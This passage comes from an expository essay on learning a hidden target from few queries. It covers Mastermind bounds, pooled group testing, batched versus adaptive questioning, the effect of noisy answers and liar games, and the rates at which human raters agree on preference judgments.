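The assistant can apply the same trick to whole groups of rules, with two groups of three replacing rules 1 and 2, and a single extra rule replacing rule 3. It takes the two questions it would use for one group of three and asks each about both groups at once, adding a different extra rule to each question. It then asks both questions again with the second group's settings reversed and the extra rules left out. The assistant learns eight rules from these four answers, and repeating the construction once more lets it learn 20 rules from eight answers. *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (Martinsson and Su, 2022) describes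 this construction, which Cantor and Mills published in 1966.

Eight answers are far fewer than the 20 that direct questions take. The assistant can write all eight questions in advance, so the saving comes from the richer replies and not from adapting the questions. When each rule is equally likely to be on or off, the number of matches in a complete list clusters around ten, so a reply carries only about 3.2 bits and a fixed set needs at least seven questions. But to count the matches, the editor has to know every one of her settings, and if she knows them, she could write them down instead.

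For large n, the best fixed set needs about 2n/log₂ n weighings. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026) adds that such a set can be constructed efficiently. Weighings chosen at random also work, but Martinsson puts the number needed at about 3.17n/log₂ n. Adaptive weighing needs at least n/log₂(n + 1), so for large n it could at best halve the number needed by the best fixed set. In 2023 Martinsson called it an important open question whether adaptive weighing can save anything like that much.

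### As many colours as positions

Adapting each guess to earlier replies matters much more when there are many colours. If a code has n positions and k colours, and the codemaker gives only black pegs, there are k^n possible codes and n + 1 possible replies to each guess, so the codebreaker needs at least n log k / log(n + 1) guesses.

Chvátal (1983), in *Mastermind*, showed that when the number of colours, k, is well below the number of positions, n, a fixed set of guesses comes within a constant factor of the counting bound. If k is less than n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero, and n is large enough, then (6 + ε) n log k / (log n − log k) guesses are enough. His proof used random guesses. With as many colours as positions, the bound is about n guesses, but his method for that case needed 2n log₂ n + 4n. For a code with 1,024 positions, the bound is 1,024 guesses and his method takes 24,576.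 Later researchers improved the constants, but the extra factor of log n remained for about 30 years, and nobody closed the gap completely for almost 40.

The early guesses are the difficulty, because their replies carry little information. Each position in a first guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so on average one position matches, and about 92% of the time the reply is 0, 1 or 2. The reply carries less than 2 bits, however long the code is. It would carry 10 bits if every number from 0 to 1,024 were equally likely.

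A codebreaker that fixes all its guesses in advance gets only about 1.88 bits from each reply, so it needs more than 5,400 guesses to find a 10,240-bit code. Doerr and colleagues proved that every fixed set needs on the order of n log n guesses. To do better, the codebreaker has to use what it learns from poor early guesses to choose later ones with more informative replies.

*On the Query Complexity of Black-Peg AB-Mastermind* (El Ouali, Glazik and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple adaptive method that looks for one correct position at a time, for codes and guesses in which no colour repeats. The codebreaker starts with a row of all the colours and shifts it one place at a time, so that each colour visits each position. The codebreaker then picks a row with at least one match and finds that match by repeatedly halving the positions where it could be. This takes fewer than (n − 3)⌈log₂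 n⌉ + 5n/2 guesses, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each halving step answers one yes or no question, so most replies still carry at most one bit.

Doerr and colleagues found a way to learn more from each reply. If a guess gets no black pegs, every colour in it is wrong at its position, so the codebreaker can rule out one colour at every position. Such replies become rare as fewer colours remain. The codebreaker therefore divides each random guess into blocks small enough that most contain no match. To find those blocks, it repeats the guess with some blocks replaced by colours it already knows are wrong there. Each reply gives the total number of matches in the unchanged blocks, as a scale gives the total weight of a group of coins. With m blocks, about m / log m guesses are enough to find the ones without a match.

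At first there are only a few large blocks, so this saves few guesses. As colours are ruled out, the blocks become smaller and more numerous, and it saves more. The first halving of the remaining colours takes about n guesses, the second n/2, the third n/3, and so on. Reaching a single colour takes log₂ n halvings, so the total is on the order of n log log n guesses.

Martinsson and Su removed the last factor. Their codebreaker first renames the colours so that each appears exactly once in the code. It then locates each colour by starting with the whole code and repeatedly finding which half of the remaining stretch contains that colour. Locating all the colours takes about n log₂ n of these steps, so a method that uses only on the order of n guesses has to settle many of them with each reply.

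One guess can combine questions about several colours only if their stretches don't overlap, and at the start they all do. The codebreaker therefore spends up to 3n guesses on single colours, which moves some of them into separate parts of the code. It then uses the trick from the three rules, which answers three questions about separate parts of the code in two guesses, as long as one of the three can only have the answer 0 or 1. The codebreaker combines questions that finish two quarters of the code with simple questions that prepare the other half. It does the same within each quarter, so some guesses combine many questions. This lets it ask informative questions before all the preparation is done.

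The total is on the order of n guesses, with high probability. Martinsson later found a method that needs no luck and covers every n and k. Li, Luo and Xu (2022), in *Playing Mastermind on quantum computers*, collect the bounds for ordinary computers. With black pegs only, and leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Number of colours, k | Guesses fixed in advance | Adaptive guesses |
|---|---|---|
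| Below n^(1−ε) | n log k / log n | n log k / log n |
| Equal to n | n log n | n |
| Above n | between n log k and k log k | k |

White pegs help mainly when there are far more colours (k) than positions (n). With only black pegs, the codebreaker may have to try nearly every colour at a position before finding the right one. White pegs let the codebreaker check in one guess whether any of n colours appear in the code, which reduces the k term in the number of guesses needed to k/n.

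Martinsson and Su's proof allows about 21 guesses per position, or about 21,000 for a code of 1,024 positions. An older method by Jäger and Peczarski, which Doerr and colleagues cite, needs at most 11,264 for a code of that length. The newer guarantee is better only for much longer codes.

Interpreting the replies also takes computation. Martinsson notes that finding a code that fits an arbitrary set of guesses and replies is NP-hard. A codebreaker that used greedy halving on a long code would face this problem after every guess. The methods of Cantor and Mills and of Martinsson and Su avoid it by arranging the questions so that simple arithmetic recovers the answer.

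### Learners whose first attempts are poor

A learner whose first attempts are nearly all bad is in the same position as a codebreaker with 1,024 colours. The judge's replies could carry a lot of information, but at first they carry very little. The problem is worse when the judge says only pass or fail. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, each verdict carries about 0.011 of a bit, so the learner needs about 88 verdicts to gain one bit.

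Mastermind suggests that such a learner should begin with narrower questions whose answers are less predictable, even if progress looks slow. In Martinsson and Su's method, each of the first questions concerns one colour and gives at most one bit of information, but these questions make it possible to combine many questions later. An assistant that knows little about what an editor wants might likewise start with short passages that each test one or two rules, then submit whole articles once it has a fair chance of getting them right.

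Making small changes to a poor first draft can be a slow way to learn. In *Price of Locality in Permutation Mastermind*, Subercaseaux (2026) studied a version of the game that became popular on TikTok, in which players try to match a hidden row of differently coloured bottles and are told after each attempt how many are in the right place. He noticed that players usually swap only a couple of bottles at a time, and proved that if each guess changes at most k positions, a player with n bottles needs at least (n² − 3n)/2k guesses in the worst case.

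With n bottles, there are n² possible pairings of a bottle with a position, and a player has to rule out almost half of them to be certain of the order. A guess that changes k positions tests only k new pairings. With 100 bottles and one swap at a time, the player may need at least 2,425 guesses. The method of El Ouali and colleagues, which can rearrange the whole row between guesses, needs fewer than 929. That minimum of 2,425 would be the same even if the codemaker pointed out exactly which of the moved bottles were right, because each swap would still test only two new pairings.

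## Sending questions out in batches

Adaptive questioning needs fewer questions but takes longer. If the editor returns her verdicts once a day, ten questions asked one after another take ten days, while a batch of 100 takes one. A learner with time for only one or two rounds will need more questions. Mathematicians have worked out in great detail how many more are needed for group testing.

### Dorfman's pooled blood tests

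In the 1940s the US Army screened recruits for syphilis with a blood test, and nearly all the results were negative. Aldridge and colleagues recount that in 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several recruits and testing the mixture. The mixture tests positive if any of those recruits is infected, so a negative result clears them all. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each recruit separately.

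Suppose 10 of 1,000 recruits are infected and the laboratory makes 100 pools of 10. At most 10 pools can be positive, so the second round takes at most 100 tests and the total is at most 200. In general, with k infected among n, the best pool size is √(n/k), and the method needs at most 2√(nk) tests. It needs fewer if infected people share a pool, and in this example 110 tests would be enough if all 10 were in the same pool.

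Laboratories that pooled Covid-19 samples mostly used this method because it is simple and needs only two rounds of a slow test. The University of Cambridge pooled its students' samples by "social bubble", typically about eight people.

An editor's verdict on a draft works like a pooled test for infection. Each rule is a sample, the rules that are on are the infected samples, and a draft is a pool of the rules it breaks. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly three of the 20 rules are on. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, so identifying the right one takes 10.2 bits of information, which requires at least 11 yes or no verdicts.

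It can come close to that. A draft that breaks four rules has a 49% chance of approval. If the editor approves it, all four rules are off. If she rejects it, the assistant submits a draft that breaks two of the four, then one that breaks a single rule from the pair that must contain an on rule. Each on rule takes three drafts to find, and the editor can approve at most four drafts that break four rules, so 13 drafts are always enough.

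### Splitting a positive pool

With 10 infected samples among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets, so the counting bound is 78 tests. Testing every sample singly takes 1,000. A method due to Hwang, which Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, analyses in a simple form, comes close to the bound:

1. Test 64 samples as one pool.
2. If the pool is negative, all 64 are healthy. Go back to step 1 with new samples.
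3. If it is positive, test half of it. If that half is positive, keep it. If it is negative, keep the other half, which must contain an infected sample and needs no test of its own.
4. Repeat step 3 until one sample remains. That sample is infected. Return any samples of unknown status to the pile and go back to step 1.

Suppose the first infected sample is number 23. The pool of samples 1 to 64 tests positive, and so does the pool of 1 to 32. The pool of 1 to 16 is negative, 17 to 24 is positive, 17 to 20 is negative, and 21 to 22 is negative, so the first infected sample must be 23 or 24. The seventh test, on 23 alone, is positive. The laboratory now knows that the first 22 samples are healthy and that number 23 is infected, and it returns the other 41 to the pile.

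Finding each infected sample takes seven tests, so finding all ten takes 70. Every other test clears 64 of the 990 healthy samples, so there can be at most 15 such tests, for a total of at most 85. The pool size matters because a pool of 64 has a roughly even chance of being negative, whereas a first test on all 1,000 samples would certainly be positive and so provide no information.

Aldridge showed that for large populations with at most half the samples infected, a well-chosen pool size keeps the worst case within 11% of the counting bound and the average within 5%.

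### Writing every pool in advance

A laboratory that wants all its results at once can choose its pools at random. For the same 1,000 samples, 200 pools work well:

1. Put each sample into each pool with probability one in ten. A typical pool then holds 100 samples, one of them infected.
2. Clear every sample that appears in a negative pool. A pool is negative with probability 0.9^10, or 0.35, so about 70 of the 200 are negative. A healthy sample has only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of missing all 70, so on average fewer than one of the 990 remains a suspect.
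3. Look for positive pools that contain only one suspect. That suspect must be infected. Each infected sample is the only infected member of about eight pools, so it nearly always has at least one pool that identifies it.
4. Treat any other suspect as healthy.

Aldridge and colleagues call this method "definite defectives". With 200 pools, it classifies all 1,000 samples correctly about 99% of the time. A simpler method stops after the second step and treats every suspect as infected. With 200 pools, it makes a mistake about half the time, and it needs about 320 pools to be right 99% of the time.

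So the random design takes as many tests as Dorfman's worst case, but only one round. It takes more than twice as many tests as splitting, which can need dozens of rounds. Part of that difference comes from this particular method, so it doesn't show how many tests the best adaptive method would save over the best one-round method.

### What adaptivity is worth

The counting bound is the same for adaptive and non-adaptive testing. *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) showed that the two also share a lower bound that allows for unreliable tests and a small chance of error. The proof resembles Shannon's proof that feedback from the receiver does not increase a communication channel's capacity. But the best known methods did not reach the lower bound, so a gap between the two kinds of testing was still possible.

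Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Group Testing*, found the exact thresholds. They considered populations in which the number infected, k, grows as a power of the population, n^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Leaving out smaller terms, the fewest tests that allow a laboratory to find every infected sample with high probability are:

- for adaptive testing, k log₂(n/k);
- for pools fixed in advance, either k log₂(n/k) or k log₂ k / ln 2, whichever is larger.

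The two thresholds are equal when θ is at most about 0.41. Above that, fixed pools need strictly more tests, and the gap widens as infections become more common. For a million samples, the change comes at about 290 infections:

| Infected among 1,000,000 | Adaptive tests | Tests fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 14,400 |
| 10,000 | 66,400 | 191,700 |

These formulas are accurate only for very large populations. For 10 infected people among 1,000, the first formula gives 66 tests, fewer than the true minimum of 78.

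The second formula for fixed pools comes from limiting how many infected samples are hidden by others. An infected sample is *masked* if every pool that contains it also contains another infected sample. All its pools would then be positive whether or not it was infected, so the results can't show that it is. Suppose about half the pools are negative, and each sample goes into L pools. Each pool that contains a given infected sample has about an even chance of containing another, so the sample is masked with probability 2^−L. With k infected samples, L must be at least log₂ k to leave no more than one masked on average. For 1,000 infected samples, that is about 10 pools per sample. When half the pools are negative, the average pool contains only ln 2, or 0.69, infected samples. Putting each of the k infected samples into log₂ k pools therefore takes k log₂ k / 0.69 pools in total. Coja-Oghlan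 and colleagues proved that no other fixed design can do better.

An adaptive laboratory avoids this by retesting doubtful samples, and one extra round is enough. In a two-round scheme that reaches the adaptive threshold, the first round uses about k log₂(n/k) pools and produces a nearly correct list of k suspects. The second round tests each suspect individually and searches the other samples for the few infections the first round missed. The individual tests add only k to the total, which is negligible in a large enough population but still about 10% with 1,000 infections among a million.

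Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also gave an efficient way to identify the infected samples from the results. In 2026, Aldridge and colleagues knew of no one who had tried the design in practice, so its benefit at ordinary sizes is unclear.

Identifying the infected samples with certainty takes more tests or more rounds. Aldridge and colleagues report that a fixed design guaranteed to identify every possible set of k infected samples requires a number of tests that grows at least as fast as k², up to the point where testing each sample individually is just as good. With two rounds, certainty takes an average of at least 1.44 times as many tests as the adaptive threshold. Four rounds can reach the threshold.

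### When a fixed share is infected

For 100,000 infections among a million samples, the formula for fixed pools gives 2.4 million tests, while testing every sample once would take only one million. In theory, individual testing is also the better choice whenever the infected share stays constant as the population grows, as one would expect of a disease with a steady prevalence. Aldridge and colleagues describe a proof that in this case no fixed design with fewer tests than samples can make the chance of a mistake approach zero, because at least one sample always has a chance of being masked that does not shrink as the population grows.

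This is consistent with the design that needed only 200 pools for 1,000 samples, 1% of them infected, because that design has about a 1% chance of making a mistake in each batch. If a laboratory used it for 1,000 separate batches of 1,000 samples, about ten batches would contain a mistake, and the laboratory would almost never get all million samples right. If it can accept a few mistakes, it can still avoid most of the tests.

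A second round of testing makes a difference even for a laboratory that wants no mistakes. The averages below come from formulas by Aldridge and colleagues and by Aldridge alone, for large populations in which each sample is infected independently. In the overlapping design, each sample goes into several pools, and the second round individually tests every sample that was not in a negative pool.

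| Tests per 1,000 samples | Rounds | 1% infected | 10% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tests | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dorfman's pools | 2 | 196 | 594 |
| Overlapping pools, then single tests | 2 | 111 | 583 |
| Splitting positive pools | many | 81 | 476 |
| Entropy (lower bound) | | 81 | 469 |

At 1% infected, two rounds achieve 97% of the saving that splitting does. At 10% they achieve 80%.

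Once the infected share reaches 38.2%, even an adaptive laboratory can't do better on average than testing individually. The editor example shows why. If each rule is on with probability one half, a draft that breaks two rules is rejected three times in four, so the verdict gives 0.81 of a bit of information, less than the full bit from a direct question.

### Problems in which two rounds are not enough

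In group testing, a single extra round can remove nearly all the disadvantage of fixing questions in advance. Other problems need more rounds, such as finding the editor's maximum sentence length among 1,000 sorted sentences. With only one round, the assistant must show her all 1,000 sentences to be certain. With two rounds, it can show her 31 evenly spaced sentences, then another 31 from the gap that contains the cut-off, for a total of 62. Three rounds take 28 sentences, and repeated halving takes ten sentences in ten rounds. Adding the second round reduces the total the most, but 62 is still about six times the minimum of ten.

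The number of rounds can matter far more than this. *Learning Multiple Secrets in Mastermind* (Prabhu and Woodruff, 2024) studies a game with a set of hidden codes, each a row of d on-or-off settings. The codebreaker proposes a row and receives the hidden code closest to it. Each answer is a complete code, which is much more than a yes or no, but the codebreaker can keep getting the same codes.

Suppose a publisher has about 200 editors, each with her own settings for the 20 rules. For every pair of rules, one editor differs from a central list of settings in exactly those two, which accounts for 190 editors. For each rule, there may also be an editor who differs from the central list in that setting alone. The assistant's task is to find out which of these 20 possible editors exist.

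If the assistant proposes a list that differs from the central one in two or more settings, the closest editor is always one of the 190. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible lists are closer to the central list than that, so a batch of 1,000 proposals written in advance has at most about a 2% chance of including one that could reveal anything about the other 20. With a second round, the assistant can work out the central list from the first round's answers, which all lie two settings away from it, and then propose the 20 lists next to it.

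Prabhu and Woodruff built harder cases by hiding one such arrangement inside a larger one. The first round then almost always reveals only the outer codes, and the codebreaker has to find the inner ones with one round fewer. They proved these limits for large d, even when the number of hidden codes is only on the order of d³:

- One round needs a number of proposals that grows exponentially with d.
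- Two rounds need at least about exp(d^(1/3)), leaving out constants in the exponent.
- With r rounds, the exponent is about d^(1/3^(r−1)), so each extra round replaces it by its cube root.

The codebreaker therefore needs a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to log log d to keep the number of proposals down to a fixed power of d. The required number of rounds grows extremely slowly, but no fixed number is enough for every d. It is not known whether any method can succeed with so few proposals, even with unlimited rounds. The paper's two-round method proposes random rows first and then every row near the codes it has found. With n hidden codes, it needs about 2^√(d log d log n) proposals, again leaving out a constant in the exponent.

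The problem is much easier with slightly different questions, where the assistant may leave settings blank and learns only how far its proposal is from the closest editor's list. It can then ask whether any editor's list begins in a certain way, since the distance is zero if one does. In each round it extends every beginning it has found by one setting. For 200 editors and 20 rules, this takes at most 8,000 questions in 20 rounds. But if the assistant has to write all its questions in advance, the number it needs still grows like 2^d, even with these questions.

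### Planning batches of judgments

A company that collects human judgments usually sends its questions out in batches, because many people can work at the same time and each new batch adds a delay. Two batches are nearly enough when the first narrows down every part of the target and leaves only a few doubts to ask about directly. Suppose a magazine has a very large rule book, and 1% of the rules are on. For every 1,000 rules, the overlapping design needs a first batch of about 78 drafts. That leaves about 32 rules in doubt, 10 of them on and 22 off, and the second batch contains a question about each one.

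Two batches are not enough when the learner can't write the useful questions until it has answers from several earlier batches. The sentence cut-off is a mild example, because each batch shows the learner only where to aim the next one. The hidden codes are a severe example, because the easiest answers to find keep the learner from seeing the others. Something similar could happen if nearly every draft had one glaring fault. The first batch would reveal little besides that fault, and the assistant would have to remove it before a second batch could reveal the next fault.

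The first batch can help the company decide whether to pay for a third. If it leaves only a few doubts that the judges can resolve directly, a second batch will be enough. If most of the answers are the same, or the remaining doubts depend on one another, the company will probably need more than two.

### What pooling assumes

Pooling saves questions only if few rules are on, and the learner has to know roughly how few. Suppose the assistant expects 10 of 1,000 rules to be on and writes drafts that each break about 100. If 10 rules are on, the editor will approve about 35% of the drafts, but if 30 are on, only about 4%, or eight in a batch of 200. A very low approval rate is therefore a sign that the drafts break too many rules. With the simpler method, which treats every rule as on until it is cleared, this underestimate would mean the assistant needs about 2.5 times as many drafts as it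 would with a correct estimate.

The assistant can estimate how many of the 1,000 rules are on by varying how many rules the drafts in its first batch break. If the editor rejects about half of the drafts that break 69 rules, about ten rules are on. If she rejects about half of those that break only 23, about 30 are on. Aldridge and colleagues report that the number of infected people in a group of n can be estimated to within a constant factor with a number of tests proportional to log n, all fixed in advance.

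Pooling also assumes that the rules don't interact, so that a draft fails only if it breaks a rule that would make it fail on its own. But an editor might forgive any single slip and still reject a draft with four, or object to two choices only when they appear together.

Splitting can hide this kind of failure. Suppose rules 1 to 4 are all off, but the editor rejects a draft that breaks all four because it looks careless. She then approves a draft that breaks rules 1 and 2, and another that breaks only rule 3. The assistant concludes that rule 4 is on, although she has never judged a draft that breaks only that rule. It can submit one to check. Checking each rule it finds this way would add ten drafts to the 85 in the larger example.

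Dorfman's method makes the problem easier to notice, because the second round tests every member of a positive pool. If the editor rejects a draft but doesn't object to any of its broken rules individually, either the rules interact or one of her answers is wrong. With drafts written in advance, the equivalent sign is a rejected draft whose broken rules all appear in drafts she approved.

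## Allowing for wrong answers

So far the editor has never made a mistake. Now suppose each of her answers is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The assistant can no longer rule out a list because of one answer, and it needs extra answers to outweigh the wrong ones.

### The information in an unreliable answer

A yes or no answer has an entropy of at most one bit. Even if the assistant already knew the editor's list, it could not be sure of her next answer, because she might make a mistake. That uncertainty amounts to h(q) bits and has nothing to do with her list. The answer therefore reveals at most

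1 − h(q) bits

about the list. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, h(0.25) is 0.81, so each answer reveals 0.19 of a bit. Her list holds 20 bits, and the assistant needs about 106 answers instead of 20.

At an error rate of 5%, the assistant would need about 28 answers, and at 40%, nearly 700. Close to 50%, halving the editor's edge over guessing quadruples the number of answers needed. At exactly 50%, her answers are no better than coin tosses and reveal nothing. An editor who was always wrong would reveal a full bit with each answer, because the assistant could reverse it.

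With random errors, the assistant can never be completely certain. If it accepts a 5% chance of getting the list wrong, it still needs at least 96 answers, by Fano's inequality. The examples below use this 5% chance and an error rate of 25%.

### Repeating a question or asking a different one

The obvious remedy is to ask about each rule several times and accept the majority answer. To get all 20 rules right 95% of the time, the assistant can be wrong about each one only about 0.25% of the time. A majority of three answers is wrong 16% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong 5% of the time. Getting down to 0.25% takes 27 answers per rule, or 540 in all.

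Many of those answers are unnecessary because the early ones often agree. If the assistant moves on once yes or no leads by six, it needs an average of about 12 answers per rule, or 239 in all.

It can do better still by asking about many rules at once. For each question, it picks about half of the rules at random and asks, "Is an odd number of these on?" Suppose it writes 170 such questions in advance, compares the answers with all 1,048,576 lists and chooses the list that the fewest answers contradict. The editor is wrong a quarter of the time, so about 42 answers will contradict the true list. About 85 will contradict any given wrong list, because two different lists give opposite answers to about half of these questions. The chance that some wrong list matches or beats the true one is below 5%.

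Error-correcting codes work the same way. Each answer is evidence about many rules at once, so answers about other groups can outweigh a mistake about one group. But few editors could answer such questions easily. If the editor got them wrong 36% of the time instead of 25%, the assistant would need about 540 questions, as many as with simple repetition.

### A fixed number of lies

The mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam independently proposed a version of this problem without probabilities. One player thinks of a number from 1 to 1,000,000 and may lie once while answering yes or no questions. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof that the other player needs 25 questions.

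The minimum comes from the counting bound. With n questions, each number now takes up n + 1 records of answers, one with no lie and one for each answer that could be the lie, so with M numbers

M(n + 1) ≤ 2^n.

For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few, because they allow only 16.8 million possible records and 25 million are required. With 25 questions, 33.6 million records are possible and 26 million are required. Andrzej Pelc proved that the smallest n that satisfies this condition is always enough when M is even. For odd M, the condition is slightly stricter.

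The same 25 questions are enough for the editor's list if she lies at most once:

1. The assistant asks about each of the 20 rules. Either all her answers were true or exactly one was a lie, which leaves 21 possibilities.
2. It asks whether all her answers about rules 11 to 20 were true.
3. If she says no, either one of those ten answers was a lie or this one is. She has no lies left, so four more answers can separate the 11 possibilities.
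4. If she says yes, either she hasn't lied yet or she lied about one of rules 1 to 10. If she hasn't lied yet, four more answers can produce five different records. Each of the other ten possibilities can produce only one. That makes 15 records, and four answers can produce 16, so the assistant can keep splitting the possibilities in the same way.

Asking about every rule twice, and a third time if the answers differ, could take 41 questions.

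When more lies are allowed, each candidate can produce more records, so by the counting argument the editor's list needs at least 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) reports that when two lies are allowed and the number of candidates is a power of two, this minimum is enough in all but finitely many cases. The questions can also be fairly simple, each asking only whether the number is in either of two ranges.

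This counting argument also explains the limit for random errors. If about qn of the n answers are wrong, there are roughly 2^(n h(q)) ways to choose which ones. Each candidate therefore needs that many records, and M × 2^(n h(q)) can be at most 2^n. So n must be at least about log₂ M / (1 − h(q)), the same limit as before.

### Searching with probabilities

When the candidates are ordered, the assistant can ask ordinary questions and still correct mistakes efficiently. Take the editor's longest acceptable sentence, which has 1,001 possible cut-offs among 1,000 sorted sentences. *Noisy binary search* finds the cut-off as follows:

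1. Give every cut-off the same probability.
2. Show the editor the sentence at the median, where half of the probability lies on each side.
3. Multiply the probabilities on the side her answer supports by 2(1 − q) and those on the other side by 2q. With q at 25%, these factors are 1.5 and 0.5.
4. Find the new median and ask again, until one cut-off is likely enough.

Suppose she rejects sentence 500. The cut-off now has a 75% probability of being below it, so the next median is near sentence 333. She approves that sentence and then another near 444. The median now moves to about sentence 556, above the sentence she rejected, so the next question checks her first answer, which is now in doubt.

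Michael Horstein devised this method in 1963 for sending messages over an unreliable channel. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) cites a proof that asking at the median minimises the remaining entropy. Burnashev and Zigangirov later analysed a version that, as Gretta and Price (2023) report in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, needs on average

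(log₂ M + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − q)/q)) / (1 − h(q))

answers, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. That is 84 answers for the sentence cut-off. Ordinary halving would need 230, because the assistant would have to ask for each of ten verdicts 23 times. For the editor's 1,048,576 lists the formula gives 137, if she can say whether her list comes before another in some fixed order.

Gretta and Price also handle error rates that rise near the cut-off, where the learner only needs a sentence that is close enough. In their experiments with a billion candidates, their method used fewer than half as many answers as repetition. Two older methods have better theoretical guarantees than repetition for very large problems, but Gretta and Price estimate that neither would beat repetition at any practical size.

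The third step requires the assistant to know q. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) combines the two approaches by sometimes repeating a comparison and sometimes moving on to a new one. It uses the answers to adjust a model's numerical weights. If the judges are always more accurate than guessing by some margin, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of weights that matter and grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

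### What adaptivity changes when answers are unreliable

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats a search with unreliable answers as communication over a noisy channel. The target is the message, each answer is one transmission, and an adaptive learner is a receiver that sends feedback. The channel is *memoryless*, meaning that one error doesn't affect the next, and Shannon proved that feedback does not raise the capacity of such a channel. The adaptive assistant therefore still needs about 106 answers to learn 20 bits reliably.

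Adapting to earlier answers makes errors rarer for the same average number of answers. *Why block length and delay behave differently if feedback is present* explains that most of this gain comes from letting the number of transmissions vary. A learner can stop early when the answers agree and continue when they conflict. *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (2021) cites an example in which a variable-length method reached 90% of capacity with fewer than 200 transmissions on average, while the best fixed-length method needed at least 3,100.

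*Posterior Matching over Binary-Input Memoryless Symmetric Channels* (Yavas, 2026) gives Burnashev's formula for the fastest the chance of failure can fall as answers are added. In a long search where 25% of answers are wrong, every two answers beyond the minimum can cut the chance of failure to about a third.

One way to allow for wrong answers is to alternate between guessing and confirming. The assistant works out the most likely list, then asks several times, "Is it exactly this?" If most of the answers are no, it starts again. This question is a poor way to begin a search, but it is useful near the end, when one list is probably right and the main remaining doubt is whether it is exactly right.

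Adaptive questioning can also reduce the computation. After 20 direct questions, the probability of a list depends only on how many answers contradict it. The 1,048,576 lists therefore fall into 21 groups, and the assistant can update each group instead of each list. Yavas uses this kind of grouping to choose exact near-even splits. For a target of K bits, the total number of steps grows roughly as K² log K, compared with K × 2^K for earlier exact methods.

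### Group testing with unreliable tests

Errors raise the lower bound for group testing by the same factor, 1 / (1 − h(q)). But Scarlett (2018) proved in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* that even adaptive testing can't always reach the new bound. A laboratory with k infected samples needs on the order of k log k tests however it chooses its pools, because each infected sample has to appear in enough tests that errors are unlikely to hide it.

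Scarlett's method works like the two-round scheme for reliable tests, except that in the second round the laboratory tests each suspect several times and takes the majority result. For 1,000 infections among a million samples and an error rate of 1%, his formula gives about 10,800 tests for the first round and 4,300 for the second, leaving out smaller terms. If the tests made no errors, about 10,000 would be enough. Repetition adds relatively few tests because the laboratory repeats them only for the suspects.

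Much less is known about fixed pools when tests can be wrong. In *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, Chen and Scarlett (2024) found the exact number of tests that two common random designs need, but another design might need fewer. Their method for identifying the infected samples checks every possible set of them, and they knew of no efficient method that needs as few tests. Adaptive testing still needs significantly fewer tests when infections are more common.

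If a constant share of the population is infected, testing every sample once is no longer enough. If each sample had only a fixed number of tests, its result would keep a fixed chance of being wrong, so some results would almost certainly be wrong in a large enough population. In *Noisy Linear Group Testing*, Hintze, Krieg and colleagues (2024) showed that n samples need a number of tests proportional to n log n, whether the tests are all chosen in advance or adapted to earlier results. They also found the exact constants and efficient methods that achieve them.

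### How often human raters disagree

Researchers often have no correct answer against which to check a preference, so they measure how often two raters agree. If both make independent errors at rate q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate a is then (1 − q)² + q², which gives

q = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Raters agree most on narrow questions. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI systems on professional tasks, raters gave the same pass or fail verdict on specific criteria 99.8% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters agreed 88.9% of the time on whether an AI response violated a given rule.

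Broader comparisons produce more disagreement. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), industry experts comparing pieces of professional work agreed 71% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preferences between AI responses. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

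People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response as before 68% of the time.

The table converts these rates into bits and shows roughly how many answers a 20-bit target would need at the theoretical limit.

| Judgment | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per answer | Answers for 20 bits |
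|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific criteria (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 20 |
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 6% | 0.68 | 30 |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71% | 18% | 0.33 | 61 |
| Same person, three days later (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% | 0.28 | 72 |
| HH-RLHF responses (Wu) | 63% | 25% | 0.20 | 102 |
| Persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 33% | 0.09 | 226 |

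These conversions are rough, partly because an average can hide large differences between questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two of the AI judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again, but many questions never produced a change and others were close to a coin toss. When reliability varies this way, the answers carry more information than the average suggests, if the learner knows which ones to trust. For example, raters who always agreed on 42% of comparisons and answered the rest at random would also agree 71% of the time, but their answers would carry 0.42 of a bit on average instead of 0.33.

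Ties also complicate the comparison. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators gave the same verdict on research ideas 44% of the time and directly contradicted each other 10% of the time. The other disagreements involved a tie.

People may also disagree because they have different standards, not because they made mistakes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Different standards could explain this, but so could random mistakes. Ignoring ties, two experts and two crowdworkers who shared the same standards and each erred independently about 18% of the time would produce the same figure.

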